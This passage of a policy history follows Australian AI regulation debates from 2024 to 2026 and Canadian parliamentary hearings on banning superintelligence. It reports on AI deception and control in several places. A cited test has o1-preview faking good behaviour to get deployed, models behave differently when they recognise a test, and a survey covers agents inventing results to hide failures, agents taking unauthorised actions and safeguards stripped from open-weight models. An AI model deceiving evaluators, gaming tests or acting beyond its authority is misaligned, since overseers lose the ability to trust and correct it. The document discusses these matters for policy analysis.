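Under option 1, the government would review existing laws one by one and add guardrails where they were missing. Under option 2, parliament would pass a framework law that defined high-risk AI and the guardrails once for the whole economy. Those definitions would have no force until parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Under option 3, parliament would pass an AI act with duties that applied directly and an independent regulator to enforce them. Existing laws that already met the act's standards would take precedence over it.

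The difference matters most for a company at the top of the supply chain. Suppose a company in California trains a frontier model, offers Australians a chatbot based on it, and lets an Australian bank build a customer service tool with it. The bank's software sends requests to the model on the company's servers. The company is a developer, and it is also a deployer because it runs the chatbot. The bank is a deployer.

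The company would have to disclose its training run to the Australian government and keep records of where its data came from. Before release, it would look for risks in every customer use it could foresee, have testers try to draw out dangerous abilities, add features for human oversight and for labelling AI output, and complete a conformity assessment. It would give the bank a summary of the model's abilities, risks and limits, and keep refining the model as it learned of failures. Since it also runs the chatbot, it would tell users they are talking to an AI and handle their complaints.

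The bank would have to monitor its own tool, train the staff who oversee it and report failures to the company. If it retrained the model, it might need a new conformity assessment and might itself count as a developer. The department asked respondents how much a deployer should be able to change a model before that happened.

| Option | What would bind the Californian company | Who would enforce it |
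|---|---|---|
| 1. Amend existing laws | Only the guardrails that fit within each existing law. Duties before release would apply only in fields that already allow them, such as medical devices | Existing regulators, each in its own field |
| 2. Framework law | A common set of guardrails, but only where another law refers to them | The same regulators, with their existing powers and penalties |
| 3. AI act | All the guardrails that apply to developers, directly | An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers |

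Under option 1, the medical devices regulator could act if someone built the model into a diagnostic tool, and the online safety regulator could act if it produced terrorist material, but it's hard to see who would check whether the model could help someone design a pathogen. Option 2 has a similar weakness, and the department admitted that existing laws might not allow a framework law's duties to apply to upstream developers. Only option 3 would reliably cover the company that trained the model.

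Even then, enforcement would be difficult. Officials acknowledged that most highly capable general-purpose models come from overseas, and they left the details of enforcement and liability until the government had chosen an option. An Australian regulator's main threat to a Californian company would probably be to keep its products out of the country. That threat might persuade the company to hand over a document or a test result, but the company could decide that such a small market wasn't worth an expensive change to the model.

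### Four weeks of consultation

The consultation closed on 4 October 2024, after four weeks, according to Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Published responses* reports over 300 submissions and includes most of them. It does not state how many respondents preferred each option, so individual submissions show the range of opinion but not which view was most common.

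Four weeks was short for a paper with 16 questions, some in several parts. The University of Sydney didn't have time to consult its Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander leaders about harms to First Nations people. The charity Good Ancestors says in *Mandatory Guardrails* that the period was less than half as long as in the 2023 consultation, and that it had no time to coordinate a response from Australians for AI Safety. The group's experts therefore made no joint submission to this consultation, although it mattered more to their cause than the Senate inquiry, where they had one.

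Good Ancestors still sent its own submission, which supported the proposal's general direction and praised the government for acknowledging catastrophic risk. Another supporter of action on extinction risk, who posted their answers online as *A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia*, wanted a law stricter for frontier developers and much looser for everyone else.

| Respondent | Preferred option | Are all general-purpose models high-risk? | Who should carry the duties? |
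|---|---|---|---|
| CHOICE | 3 | Yes | Developers and deployers, along the whole supply chain |
| University of Sydney | 3 | No | Developers and deployers equally |
| Farthing and colleagues | 2 or 3 | No settled view | Developers test first, and deployers can rely on the results unless they change the model or its use |
| AIIA | A narrow version of 2 | No | Separate duties for model developers, application developers and deployers |
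| *A Response to Proposals* | A separate act for frontier models, and probably 2 for the rest | No, only frontier models | Frontier developers |

### An AI act or something smaller

Consumer and rights groups mostly wanted the act. CHOICE argued that uneven laws protect people in some markets but not in others, and pointed out that Australia already has separate acts for medicines, aviation and gene technology. It wanted an AI commissioner who could seek civil and criminal penalties. *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), from the communications consumers' group ACCAN, backed option 3 with an independent regulator. *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), from the think tank Per Capita, also recommended an AI act and a commissioner.

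Two supporters of the act worried about how long it would take. The Australian Academy of Science (2024) thought the act, option 3, would be the slowest option to implement, but that the guardrails' usefulness depended directly on how quickly they were introduced. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Guardrails for High-risk AI* (2024) described an act as "neither a panacea nor a timely solution" and asked the government to keep fixing the most urgent harms through other laws. It also called for a ban on some uses of AI, and for a halt to facial recognition in decisions with serious effects on people until a specific law was in place.

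The department, however, expected option 1 to be slower to cover the whole economy, because each agency would have to find the gaps in its own laws and then get amendments through parliament. Both views could be right, since some sectors could get new rules quickly under option 1 while others might wait for years.

The AIIA called option 3 heavy-handed. It argued that the EU's definition of AI could cover a spreadsheet's sum function, and that a single act could override laws that already dealt with specific harms. The second objection is weak, because the government had planned to let existing laws take precedence where they were good enough. The AIIA said it preferred option 2, the framework law, but it wanted principles "rather than explicit legislation", with the details left to standards. A framework law has no force until other laws refer to it, and without explicit requirements a regulator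 would have very little to enforce.

Two other critics also wanted narrower rules. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*, Brooks (2024) argued for duties tailored to specific AI systems. In *Comments to Australia’s Department of Industry, Science and Resources*, Omaar (2024) asked policymakers to set objectives for each sector before introducing any guardrails.

Both sides made arguments about innovation. The AIIA feared that strict rules would keep useful products out of Australia. The University of Sydney, which develops and uses AI itself, had noticed that many businesses, even large ones, didn't know what they were allowed to do, and it thought a clear act would help them. The university was also the respondent most worried about regulatory capture, in which large American technology companies could influence a regulator to weaken the rules in their favour.

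### Whether every general-purpose model is dangerous

Submitters with otherwise differing views objected to the plan to treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. The University of Sydney, which runs several chatbots on such models, said it would consider a chatbot that answers questions about university policy potentially high-risk if released to students without adjustments, but not if used by a few policy staff who understood its limitations. The AIIA gave customer service chatbots and small language models as examples of low-risk AI.

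These are good examples, but they all concern how people use a model, and looking only at uses would reopen the gap that the Gradient Institute had identified in 2023. The university partly accepted this and listed a model's potential for unexpected behaviour among the signs of high risk. The AIIA wanted to call AI high-risk only when there was "a clear and imminent threat of harm". Hardly any newly trained model would meet that test, however dangerous it might become if misused.

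Good Ancestors objected more broadly that a single set of guardrails for all models, developers and deployers would regulate some too much, others too little, or both. This criticism fits the university's case well, since the developer of a small chatbot for policy staff could have nearly all the duties of a frontier developer. But the charity's description of the proposal is a little unfair, because the guardrails applied only to high-risk and general-purpose AI and officials had said they would need tailoring.

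The department's paper described the EU's compromise, which applies some duties to all general-purpose models and further duties to those that pose "systemic risk". A similar division in Australia could have satisfied the university and Good Ancestors, though the AIIA disliked the EU's use of a computing power threshold to separate the two groups and expected that threshold to become obsolete soon.

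### Developers, deployers and auditors

CHOICE and the University of Sydney wanted duties all along the supply chain. The university argued that deployers who share legal responsibility will use their buying power to demand safer products. This could work for a large bank choosing between suppliers, but a small business has little bargaining power over the company behind its chatbot. Farthing and colleagues wanted to let deployers rely on a developer's tests as long as they used the product as intended. They compared developers to carmakers, who have to watch for faults after they sell a car.

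The AIIA complained that the two roles overlapped. For instance, a business whose data keeps feeding back into a model's training might become a developer without intending to. The association also objected to disclosing training data, which it regarded as a trade secret, and argued that testing a model's outputs is a better way to assess its performance. Output testing is probably better for assessing accuracy, but it doesn't help an artist find out whether a company copied their work.

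The AIIA and Farthing and colleagues both thought that AI auditing was immature, but they disagreed about who should check AI systems. The AIIA wanted companies to be able to check their own, because AI auditors had no agreed professional standards. Farthing and colleagues wanted independent auditors to certify most high-risk systems and a regulator to certify the riskiest. They noted that companies had avoided the requirements of a New York City law that requires audits of hiring software, and had failed to publish poor results. This suggests that compulsory audits can fail too, but companies that hide the poor results of independent audits are unlikely to be more honest about their own checks.

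CHOICE surveyed 1,058 households in early 2024, and 69% agreed that the government should have an independent third party assess the risks of AI products before release. The statement didn't mention who would pay, so the figure shows support for the principle more than for any particular scheme.

### Regulating only the frontier

*A Response to Proposals for AI Legislation in Australia* argued that most of the government's proposals paper was about the wrong problems. It divided AI's harms into those that come from incompetence, such as misidentifying a face, and those that come from ability, such as helping to create a disease. The first kind should shrink as AI improves, it said, while the second will grow.

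The respondent thought the worst danger was that AI would cause an unintended existential catastrophe. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that is smarter, has more resources and stays switched on. A very capable system might therefore seek all three, even if its developers had given it a harmless goal, and end up competing with people for resources. The respondent cited a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model, in an artificial scenario with conflicting goals, tried to fake good behaviour so that the company would deploy it. The test shows that a model can act deceptively to reach a goal, but not how likely the later steps in the argument are.

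The respondent wanted to regulate the development and first deployment of frontier models and almost nothing else. Developers would need separate licences before training, during training and before release. An independent body would grant each one only if a catastrophe was unlikely. Developers would also have to be able to shut their models down. The rules might apply to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, a figure taken from a Californian bill, but the respondent preferred a limit that rose with the strongest current model. One version of that limit would cover any model trained with at least a hundredth as much computation as the largest. Models already in use, such as GPT-4, would face few or no new rules.

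This would have spared the University of Sydney's chatbots and been much tougher on frontier developers than the government's plan. But harms don't divide neatly into those caused by incompetence and those caused by ability. A better facial recognition system makes fewer mistakes but is also more useful for surveillance, so some of the harms that worry rights groups will also grow as systems become more capable.

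A bigger problem is that frontier developers mostly train and first release their models overseas, and the respondent broadly opposed regulating AI once it had been deployed anywhere in the world. An Australian law on those terms would rarely have applied to a frontier model. The respondent knew that Australian rules alone couldn't remove the danger, and wanted a law simple enough for other countries to copy, with diplomatic pressure on them to do so. Good Ancestors also wanted Australia to be "courageous" and use its domestic rules to influence companies' behaviour worldwide. This depends on what larger countries do, and neither submission's published argument includes a reason why they would follow Australia.

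### What the guardrails would have done about catastrophic risk

The danger that Australian advocates mentioned most often was a model that helps someone create a biological weapon. Guardrail 4 would have required the developer to test the model for dangerous abilities, and guardrail 9 would have let authorities see the results. AIDA's amended text did not require adversarial testing by name. Good Ancestors reasonably thought that some of the guardrails could make a real difference at leading AI labs.

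The proposal's weakness was that it didn't clearly require a company to withhold a model after a bad test result. Under guardrail 2, the company would reduce the risk in proportion to its severity and, in the worst cases, might have to reconsider whether to deploy the model. Leading AI companies had already promised more in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit. According to Farthing and colleagues, they agreed to set thresholds of unacceptable risk and not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep it below them. The thresholds were unclear and nobody could enforce the promise, but a law could have fixed both problems by making it binding.

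Loss of control would have been harder for the guardrails to address. Guardrail 5 relied on qualified people to understand a system's output and intervene, which works less well if the system is more capable than they are or is trying to mislead them. Testing has a similar limitation, because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The respondent who wanted frontier licences raised this problem and cited Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which had remarked during one test that a sentence looked out of place and might be there to test it.

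The conformity assessment would also have come too late to prevent an accident in the laboratory or the theft of a model before release. Only the duty to disclose training runs specifically targeted the development of the most powerful models. Companies would have had to tell the Australian government that they were training one, but officials proposed no power to stop the training. The United States already required similar reports under an executive order, so American companies would mainly have been giving Australia information that the US government already had.

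## Election letters, a safety institute and the end of the guardrails plan, 2025

The consultation on mandatory guardrails closed in October 2024, and the government entered 2025 without a bill. Australian advocates spent the year asking for an AI safety institute and an AI Act that would make the guardrails binding. The government announced the institute in November. In December it published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and left out the guardrails.

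### An economic case for safety

In January 2025 Good Ancestors asked the Treasury to spend A$8 million to A$50 million a year on an AI safety institute. The charity's *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) presented this mainly as an economic investment. It estimated that AI could be worth between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year to Australia by 2030, and argued that a lack of trust was the main barrier to adoption. Australia has a good record in mining safety, aviation and food biosecurity, and the charity thought the country could apply that experience to testing AI systems for customers abroad.

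The charity pointed out that the institute would cost at most about 0.1% of what AI could add to the economy each year. That comparison isn't very informative, because Australia would get much of that benefit without an institute. A better comparison would use the extra adoption an institute would cause, which is far harder to estimate.

The argument also assumes that people avoid technology they don't trust. But the University of Melbourne study that Good Ancestors cites for low trust in AI also found that half of Australians use it regularly. Many people evidently use AI without trusting it much, though trust may still matter for more serious uses, such as medical advice.

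### The election letter and the scorecard

On 24 March 2025, before the federal election, Australians for AI Safety published an open letter asking the next government for the institute and the act. Its signatories included Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, and Paul Salmon, a professor who studies how people and technology interact. According to the group's *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election* (2025), Australia was the only signatory of the Seoul Declaration without an institute.

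In its letter, the group compared AI with aviation. It argued that strict safety rules had allowed airlines to flourish, and that AI would also do better once independent testing and clear legal duties had earned the public's confidence. The comparison is useful for deciding who should carry the duties, since a small business can't inspect a language model any more than a passenger can inspect a jet engine. It is less useful as a guide to testing, because engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a frontier model is safe.

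Noetel (2026) later quantified the comparison in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. In a survey, 94% of Australians expected AI to meet aviation safety standards, but experts' assessments implied a risk 4,000 times higher, equivalent to five Dreamliners crashing every day. AI isn't killing people at anything near that rate. The figure expresses experts' forecasts in terms of plane crashes, so it is only as reliable as those forecasts.

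Greg Sadler expected an AI safety institute to be an easier request than an AI Act. In March 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, had complained to the Trump administration about Australia's proposed rules for high-risk AI. Sadler wrote in Open Forum's *Time for an Australian AI safety institute?* that an AI Act had merit but "might face a rocky political path". He thought an institute would avoid that risk and give Australia some expertise of its own.

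On 30 April the group published a scorecard of the parties' positions. The Greens, the Animal Justice Party, the Indigenous-Aboriginal Party of Australia and Trumpet of Patriots fully backed both requests, as did Senator David Pocock and some other independents. The Libertarian Party mostly opposed them as "government schemes". Labor and the Coalition, the only two groups with a realistic chance of governing, each got a question mark. Australians for AI Safety's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the Coalition accusing Labor of failing to act, but the Coalition didn't take a clear position on either request.

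The group later said tens of thousands of people had used the scorecard. That is a lot for a small campaign, but the leading parties don't seem to have felt much pressure. Sinha, in *The election campaign ignored AI. It's a dangerous blind spot*, recalled hearing no serious mention of AI from the major parties or in the televised debates.

Labor won, and Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic as industry minister. On 14 May, his first day, Ayres received an open letter from Australians for AI Safety with the same two requests. The group also sent it to Andrew Charlton, the new assistant minister for technology, and said that hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens had signed. An accompanying white paper from Good Ancestors also suggested hosting the next international AI summit in Australia. The group framed its case around the Treasurer's productivity agenda, but the government's main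 adviser on productivity soon gave the opposite advice about the guardrails.

### The Productivity Commission's advice

The Productivity Commission is an independent body that advises the government on economic policy. In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked it to look for ways to raise productivity, including through data and digital technology. In its interim report in August 2025, the commission recommended in draft that the government pause work on the guardrails until agencies had reviewed how well existing laws dealt with AI (reprinted in barnoldlaw, 2025). *Productivity Commission says government must pause plan for 'mandatory guardrails' on AI* (Evans, 2025) reports that the commission thought AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and worried that heavy regulation would hinder this.

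In its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), the Productivity Commission preferred laws that target a harm, whatever technology causes it. For instance, the law should treat discrimination against job applicants the same way whether or not the employer used AI. A rule that covered only AI would leave a loophole for other methods and might discourage employers from using a better tool. The commission therefore wanted AI-specific rules only as a last resort, where agencies couldn't adapt existing law and a technology-neutral rule wouldn't work.

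It considered the ten guardrails reasonable as voluntary guidance but objected to making them law, because they would apply regardless of what existing rules already did and would treat general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold as inherently high-risk. It also found no international consensus to follow, since countries and US states with broad AI laws made up only about 35% of the economy of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

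This argument works well for hiring software but is less convincing for frontier models. The commission itself gives cars as an exception. Australia requires imported vehicle models to meet national design rules because the government decided that technology-neutral laws wouldn't do enough about design defects. Frontier models are also usually imported, and their users can't repair their faults, so safety advocates could have used the commission's own example against it.

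Technology companies had been making similar objections to the guardrails. One argument in submissions to the commission and to the guardrails consultation was that larger organisations already followed similar practices. If so, the guardrails would have added less protection than supporters hoped, and complying with them would have cost those organisations less than opponents feared.

In *Harnessing data and digital technology*, its response to the interim report, the Law Council of Australia, the lawyers' national body, supported reviewing existing laws first and opposed a comprehensive AI act. But it wanted work on the guardrails to continue because the technology was changing so fast. Gradient Institute (2025) complained that the commission's AI recommendations "are not about AI", pointing to general principles such as proportionality and technology neutrality.

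Chalmers said in August that the government would analyse both strategies. The same Harden Murrumburrah Express report described a survey of more than 2,000 people for the Minderoo Foundation, a philanthropic organisation. Of those surveyed, 68% said clear laws would make them more likely to trust AI, and 59% wanted rules even if they limited AI's benefits. This supports the advocates' claim that regulation builds trust, although people don't predict their own attitudes very reliably.

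### Five threats and 64 experts

On 19 August, Good Ancestors published its AI Legislation Stress Test. Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) presented it as the gap analysis the government had asked for. The title referred to a disagreement within Labor between Ayres, who favoured lighter regulation, and Husic, by then a backbencher, who was still calling for a comprehensive law.

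The charity surveyed 64 people with expertise in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. They came from universities, law firms and AI labs, among other places. Using a method adapted from Britain's national risk assessment, they answered three questions about each of five threats:

- Are the government's current measures adequate?
- How likely is the threat to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years? (Moderate meant at least nine deaths, 18 casualties or A$20 million in costs.)
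- How severe would the harm be if it happened?

Two of the threats involve AI agents. An unreliable agent fails at the task its user set, and may invent results to cover the failure. An agent takes an unauthorised action when it competently does something its user never asked for, such as breaking into a database while doing market research. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. Good Ancestors cited research in which removing safeguards raised models' compliance with dangerous requests from under 5% to about 95%.

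| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely (55% chance or more) | At least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs, if it happens | Over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs, if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 78% | 71% | 48% | Not stated |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | 80% | 47% | 43% | 9% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 86% | 52% | 67% | 17% |
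| Access to dangerous capabilities | 84% | 33% | 77% | 42% |
| Loss of control | 93% | 18% | 74% | 54% |

*Share of the experts who gave each answer, from Good Ancestors.*

The experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, such as help building a biological weapon or carrying out an advanced cyber attack. An article about the results, The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), put the chance of this happening at 40–50% and the likely damage at 201 to 1,000 deaths, or A$2 billion to A$20 billion, a year. The likelihood question set a low threshold, which one large cyber attack could meet without killing anybody, so the two estimates together don't mean a 40–50% chance of hundreds of deaths.

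The sample may also have leaned towards people who were already worried. Good Ancestors was campaigning for an AI Act at the time, and at least one contributor, the AI governance researcher Alexander Saeri, had backed stronger safeguards in its election publicity. A survey of opinions also can't show which section of which law falls short. The Productivity Commission's preferred model was the medicines and medical devices regulator's review of its own legislation.

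The charity's main point holds whatever the percentages are. The commission wanted each gap analysis to come from an agency that already understood a particular use of AI. The medical devices regulator can do this for diagnostic software and the aviation regulator for aircraft, but no regulator was responsible for a general-purpose model before anyone had put it to a specific use. According to Good Ancestors, no Australian rule required developers to check models for dangerous knowledge or stopped them from releasing a model that had it.

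Sadler compared leaving Australian businesses to manage such risks to telling drivers to install their own airbags. In its August submission to Home Affairs, his charity described an AI Act aimed mostly at developers, who would have to publish their safety policies and an assessment of each new model. A regulator or minister could make developers follow recognised international standards. Open-weight models would need stronger safeguards than others because nobody can recall them. The charity accepted that existing regulators could handle many other risks if they had enough resources.

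### What the institute can and cannot do

Advocates got their first request in November, when *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) promised a "hub of AI safety expertise" within government. Sadler welcomed it, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who had said Australia "desperately" needed an institute, said "Bravo!". The idea also had support beyond the safety groups. According to Information Age, the Business Council of Australia and the national academy of engineering had asked for an institute too. The Coalition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, said the institute didn't make up for Labor's "dithering".

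The institute belongs to the industry department. Its job is to test frontier models, publish research, work with similar institutes abroad, and tell ministers and regulators about risks and about laws that may need updating. The government's description covers both "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train a model, and "downstream" harms to the people affected by its use. Advocates had spent two years trying to get officials to take upstream risks seriously. Saeri and Noetel, who research AI risk at the University of Queensland, wanted the institute to concentrate on frontier AI, and Noetel wanted a leader with credibility in Silicon Valley.

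The institute has no enforcement powers. If its staff found that a new chatbot could help someone design a pathogen, they could warn ministers, alert other countries and publish the result, but they couldn't fine the company or keep the chatbot off the market. Noetel expected that the staff would have to negotiate with companies for access to models.

Ayres and Charlton also said the institute would help ensure that AI companies complied with Australian law. This is useful in areas such as consumer protection and privacy, which have laws to comply with, but it does little about dangerous capabilities if no law covers them. Advocates have little basis for objecting to the institute's lack of power, since Good Ancestors had asked for "a technical, not regulatory, body" and wanted the powers to come from the AI Act.

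The budget is easier to criticise. The government announced A$29.9 million, but its reply to the Senate inquiry gave the figure as A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year (Australian Government, 2026). That averages about A$7.5 million a year for the first four years, slightly below the range Good Ancestors had asked for. The charity's submission put Britain's institute at £100 million. Saeri warned that probing frontier models takes expensive computing power as well as good staff. Fraser (2026), a legal academic, thought the institute couldn't do everything expected of it on that money.

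Hiring could be difficult too. Good Ancestors polled 139 professionals in AI safety and policy in late 2025. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reported that experts were excited about the institute but warned that too much bureaucracy could put off the best candidates. By July 2026, Charlton was calling the institute "a national testing capability". Weatherall (2026), in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, still wanted more ambition.

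### The National AI Plan

The second request failed, at least for now. The government rejected the standalone law that Husic had pushed for when it released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025). Most of the plan was about investment, data centres, skills and wider use of AI.

The government gave its reasons in the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. It argued that Australia already had strong laws, most of them technology-neutral, and that existing regulators knew their fields best. It said those regulators could deal with particular harms as they appeared, and that the government could change the law where necessary. As evidence, it cited a Treasury review that found consumers had the same protections for AI products as for any others.

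That evidence has little bearing on frontier models. Consumer law can help someone who buys a faulty AI product, but the victims of a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attacker. The chapter mentioned artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most tasks) only as a future prospect for security agencies to discuss with their foreign partners. For a major AI incident, the government would rely on its existing crisis framework, to which Good Ancestors had asked it to add a separate plan for AI.

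Fraser's main complaint was that the government had abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation" after two and a half years of consultation and expert advice. This is a little harsh, because the Productivity Commission had publicly made a detailed case against them and the government's reasons broadly matched it. But in 2024 the government had found that many existing laws didn't apply to AI developers and took effect only after something had gone wrong, and it didn't explain in the safety chapter why that was no longer a problem. Fraser was right that the government hadn't acknowledged the contradiction.

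Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the decision "a major reversal". Digital Rights Watch said in its *Media Release* (2025) that the plan "folds to Big Tech", though it welcomed the promises of stronger regulators and privacy reform. The Greens senator David Shoebridge, quoted in Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government's AI plan 'abandons' safety guardrails*, dismissed the government's "glib assurances" about existing laws. Timothy Koskie, a media researcher at the University of Sydney, said in comments collected by Scimex that existing laws had already failed to protect industries such as news from digital platforms, and doubted that they would cope better with AI.

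Other academics agreed with the government. Niloufer Selvadurai, a law professor at Macquarie University, thought that building on existing law would avoid the gaps and overlaps that new technology laws often create. Javaan Chahl, an engineer at the University of South Australia, argued that it was nearly impossible to define AI precisely enough for a court without also covering ordinary software. That is a problem for a law that covers the whole economy, but less so for one limited to a few very large models, which a regulator could identify by their capabilities or the computing power used to train them.

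Fraser says the guardrails "evaporated" when Ayres replaced Husic. The timing fits, and Husic went on arguing for an AI Act after he lost the job. But the commission's advice arrived less than three months after the change of minister, and technology companies were objecting throughout, so it's hard to say how much difference Husic would have made if he had stayed. In February 2026, the government also dropped a planned advisory body of AI experts, after spending 15 months and A$200,000 setting it up.

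Ayres left some room to change course. He described the guardrails as on hold for now, according to Region (2025), and the plan said the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if Australia needed more regulation. Less than a year later, the government announced binding duties for frontier AI companies.

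## Canada after the Act: committee studies and the call to ban superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

When AIDA died in January 2025, Canada had a voluntary code for generative AI and a new safety institute, but no AI law. Over the next two years, committees in both houses of parliament studied AI, and more than 30 MPs and senators backed an international ban on superintelligence. The government introduced a bill on chatbots but did not bring back a general AI act.

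### An institute, a code and an AI minister

By March 2025, more than 40 organisations had signed the code that Champagne launched in 2023, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), but companies that broke the code still faced no penalty.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It tests and studies advanced models but, like Australia's institute, can't order a company to change or withdraw one. The national AI strategy of June 2026 gave it another C$50 million. It also gets British help through a partnership on AI security that Canada and the United Kingdom renewed in October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

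Mark Carney replaced Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025 and made Evan Solomon, a former journalist, Canada's first AI minister that May. Solomon had to decide whether to try again to pass an AI law. Michael Geist (2025) called this a quandary, because the Trudeau government had modelled its bill on the EU's approach, which other countries were now turning away from.

Solomon announced in June that Canada would not pursue comprehensive AI regulation alone, according to *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* (da Mota, Hall and Osborne, 2025). He later ruled out reviving AIDA in full but still planned a new privacy law, The Logic reported. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws* quotes him promising regulation that was "light, tight, right" and wouldn't "choke off" innovators. On another occasion he described a middle course between the EU on one side and the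 United States and China on the other. The Logic reported that he thought those two countries saw any regulation as a constraint on their security and industry.

A country of Canada's size has good reason to copy rules that companies already follow elsewhere. But a government that waits for an international consensus lets the countries that least want one block its rules. According to Solomon, those countries included the two where companies build nearly all frontier models.

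Safety advocates had one prominent ally among the government's advisers, Yoshua Bengio. In March 2025 the government added executives from Cohere, AltaML and the retailer Canadian Tire to its AI advisory council and set up a separate safety and security group under Bengio. He spoke just before Solomon at the forum where the minister described his middle course. Bengio warned that whoever controls AI could "dominate the world" and that Canada's democracy could weaken if the country couldn't compete.

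Solomon's main project was the national AI strategy. A task force had 30 days to advise on it, and 6,500 people filled in an online form. Solomon expected to publish the strategy by January 2026, but it came out on 4 June. Avi Lewis, the leader of the New Democrats, thought it offered businesses a great deal and workers very little. He called it "heavy on hype, but light on the right guardrails" in a statement from the NDP (2026).

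### Leahy and Alfour at the ethics committee

By then, the House ethics committee had begun its own study of AI and its regulation. On 1 December 2025, it heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran Conjecture, an AI safety research firm. Both disclosed their ties to ControlAI, which Alfour had helped to found and Leahy advised. Their evidence was the fullest case yet made to Canadian MPs for a ban on superintelligence (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, 2025).

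Leahy defined superintelligence as AI that is more competent than all humans at every relevant cognitive task and can act beyond human control. He argued that leading companies were openly trying to build it, and that some scientists expected it by 2030 or sooner. Developers train modern AI systems on huge amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, and nobody can tell from the result why a system behaves as it does. Engineers therefore can't design safety in from the start the way they do with a nuclear reactor.

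He also worried about timing. Companies were using AI to automate AI research, and once a system could build better versions of itself, progress might become too fast for anyone to respond. He said it might be too late to act by the time the danger was obvious.

The part about understanding is the strongest. Hardly any researchers claim to know in detail how a large model works, although the 3% figure Leahy cited is an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive that isn't based on any measurement. The step from "nobody understands it" to "it will probably escape control" needs more support, because people have safely used medicines and materials long before understanding them. Leahy would reply that a medicine doesn't try to get around the doctor, and the disagreement is largely about whether a very capable AI system would.

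Leahy asked for three things:

1. that the government publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat that could cause human extinction
2. that Canada start negotiating an international agreement to prohibit it, with limits on precursors such as self-improving AI
3. that Canada prevent anyone from developing it on Canadian soil

His precedents were the 1987 Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the nuclear treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed the same year. Both show that rivals can agree to give something up. The Montreal Protocol was easier in one respect, since chemical companies could sell substitutes. An AI company that stops short of superintelligence can keep selling ordinary AI but must give up the product its investors may be hoping for.

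Alfour explained in more detail how a ban might work. He said every country should halt any attempt to build superintelligence at home, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it as much as any other. Precursors such as data centres and hacking skills are harder to restrict, he said, because they have legitimate civilian or military uses. A country that restricted them on its own would be at a disadvantage while others went ahead, so he argued that they need an international agreement. He added that systems that do AI research without human oversight have narrower uses. The chair cut him off for time as he was starting to explain what Canada could do by itself.

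The MPs asked sensible questions. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, asked whether Canada would fall behind if it slowed down and others didn't. Alfour answered that Canada would lose nothing by stopping work on superintelligence, because no country could control the result. This argument will convince only people who already accept that superintelligence is uncontrollable. A government that trusts its engineers to control it would still see an advantage in being ahead of other countries, and so would one that plans to stop just short of building it.

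Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked how important public bodies like the Canadian AI Safety Institute were. Alfour thought they were useful but that the time for only measuring had passed. He said that if the goal had been to make sure AI wasn't good at hacking or persuasion, "that is already lost", and institutes were now recording how much better it was getting. This is a reasonable criticism of an institute with no powers, though a ban would need the kind of testing the institute does, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a company was approaching the limit.

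Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois found the presentations compelling but raised a common objection. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he said some people would call them alarmist because they think superintelligence is a long way off. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Leahy and Alfour were asking for a treaty, and treaties take years to negotiate. Even someone who expected superintelligence in the late 2030s might want to start soon.

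Lapointe asked Malo Bourgon where a global conversation should happen. Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. According to openparliament.ca, he mentioned the UN and the OECD but wasn't sure which was best, and thought it mattered more that the people in charge understood the problem. Another witness, according to the House of Commons record, wanted public hearings across the country so that Canadians could be informed and consulted.

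MPs heard the extinction argument repeatedly, but mostly from people who campaign together. Miotti says ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings in Canada, and his list of witnesses includes himself, his colleague Samuel Buteau, Leahy, Bourgon, two leaders of the Future of Life Institute and the Montreal researcher David Krueger. The committee also heard other views, and Hardy remarked on how far apart the witnesses were.

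### Agents, jobs and contracts at INDU

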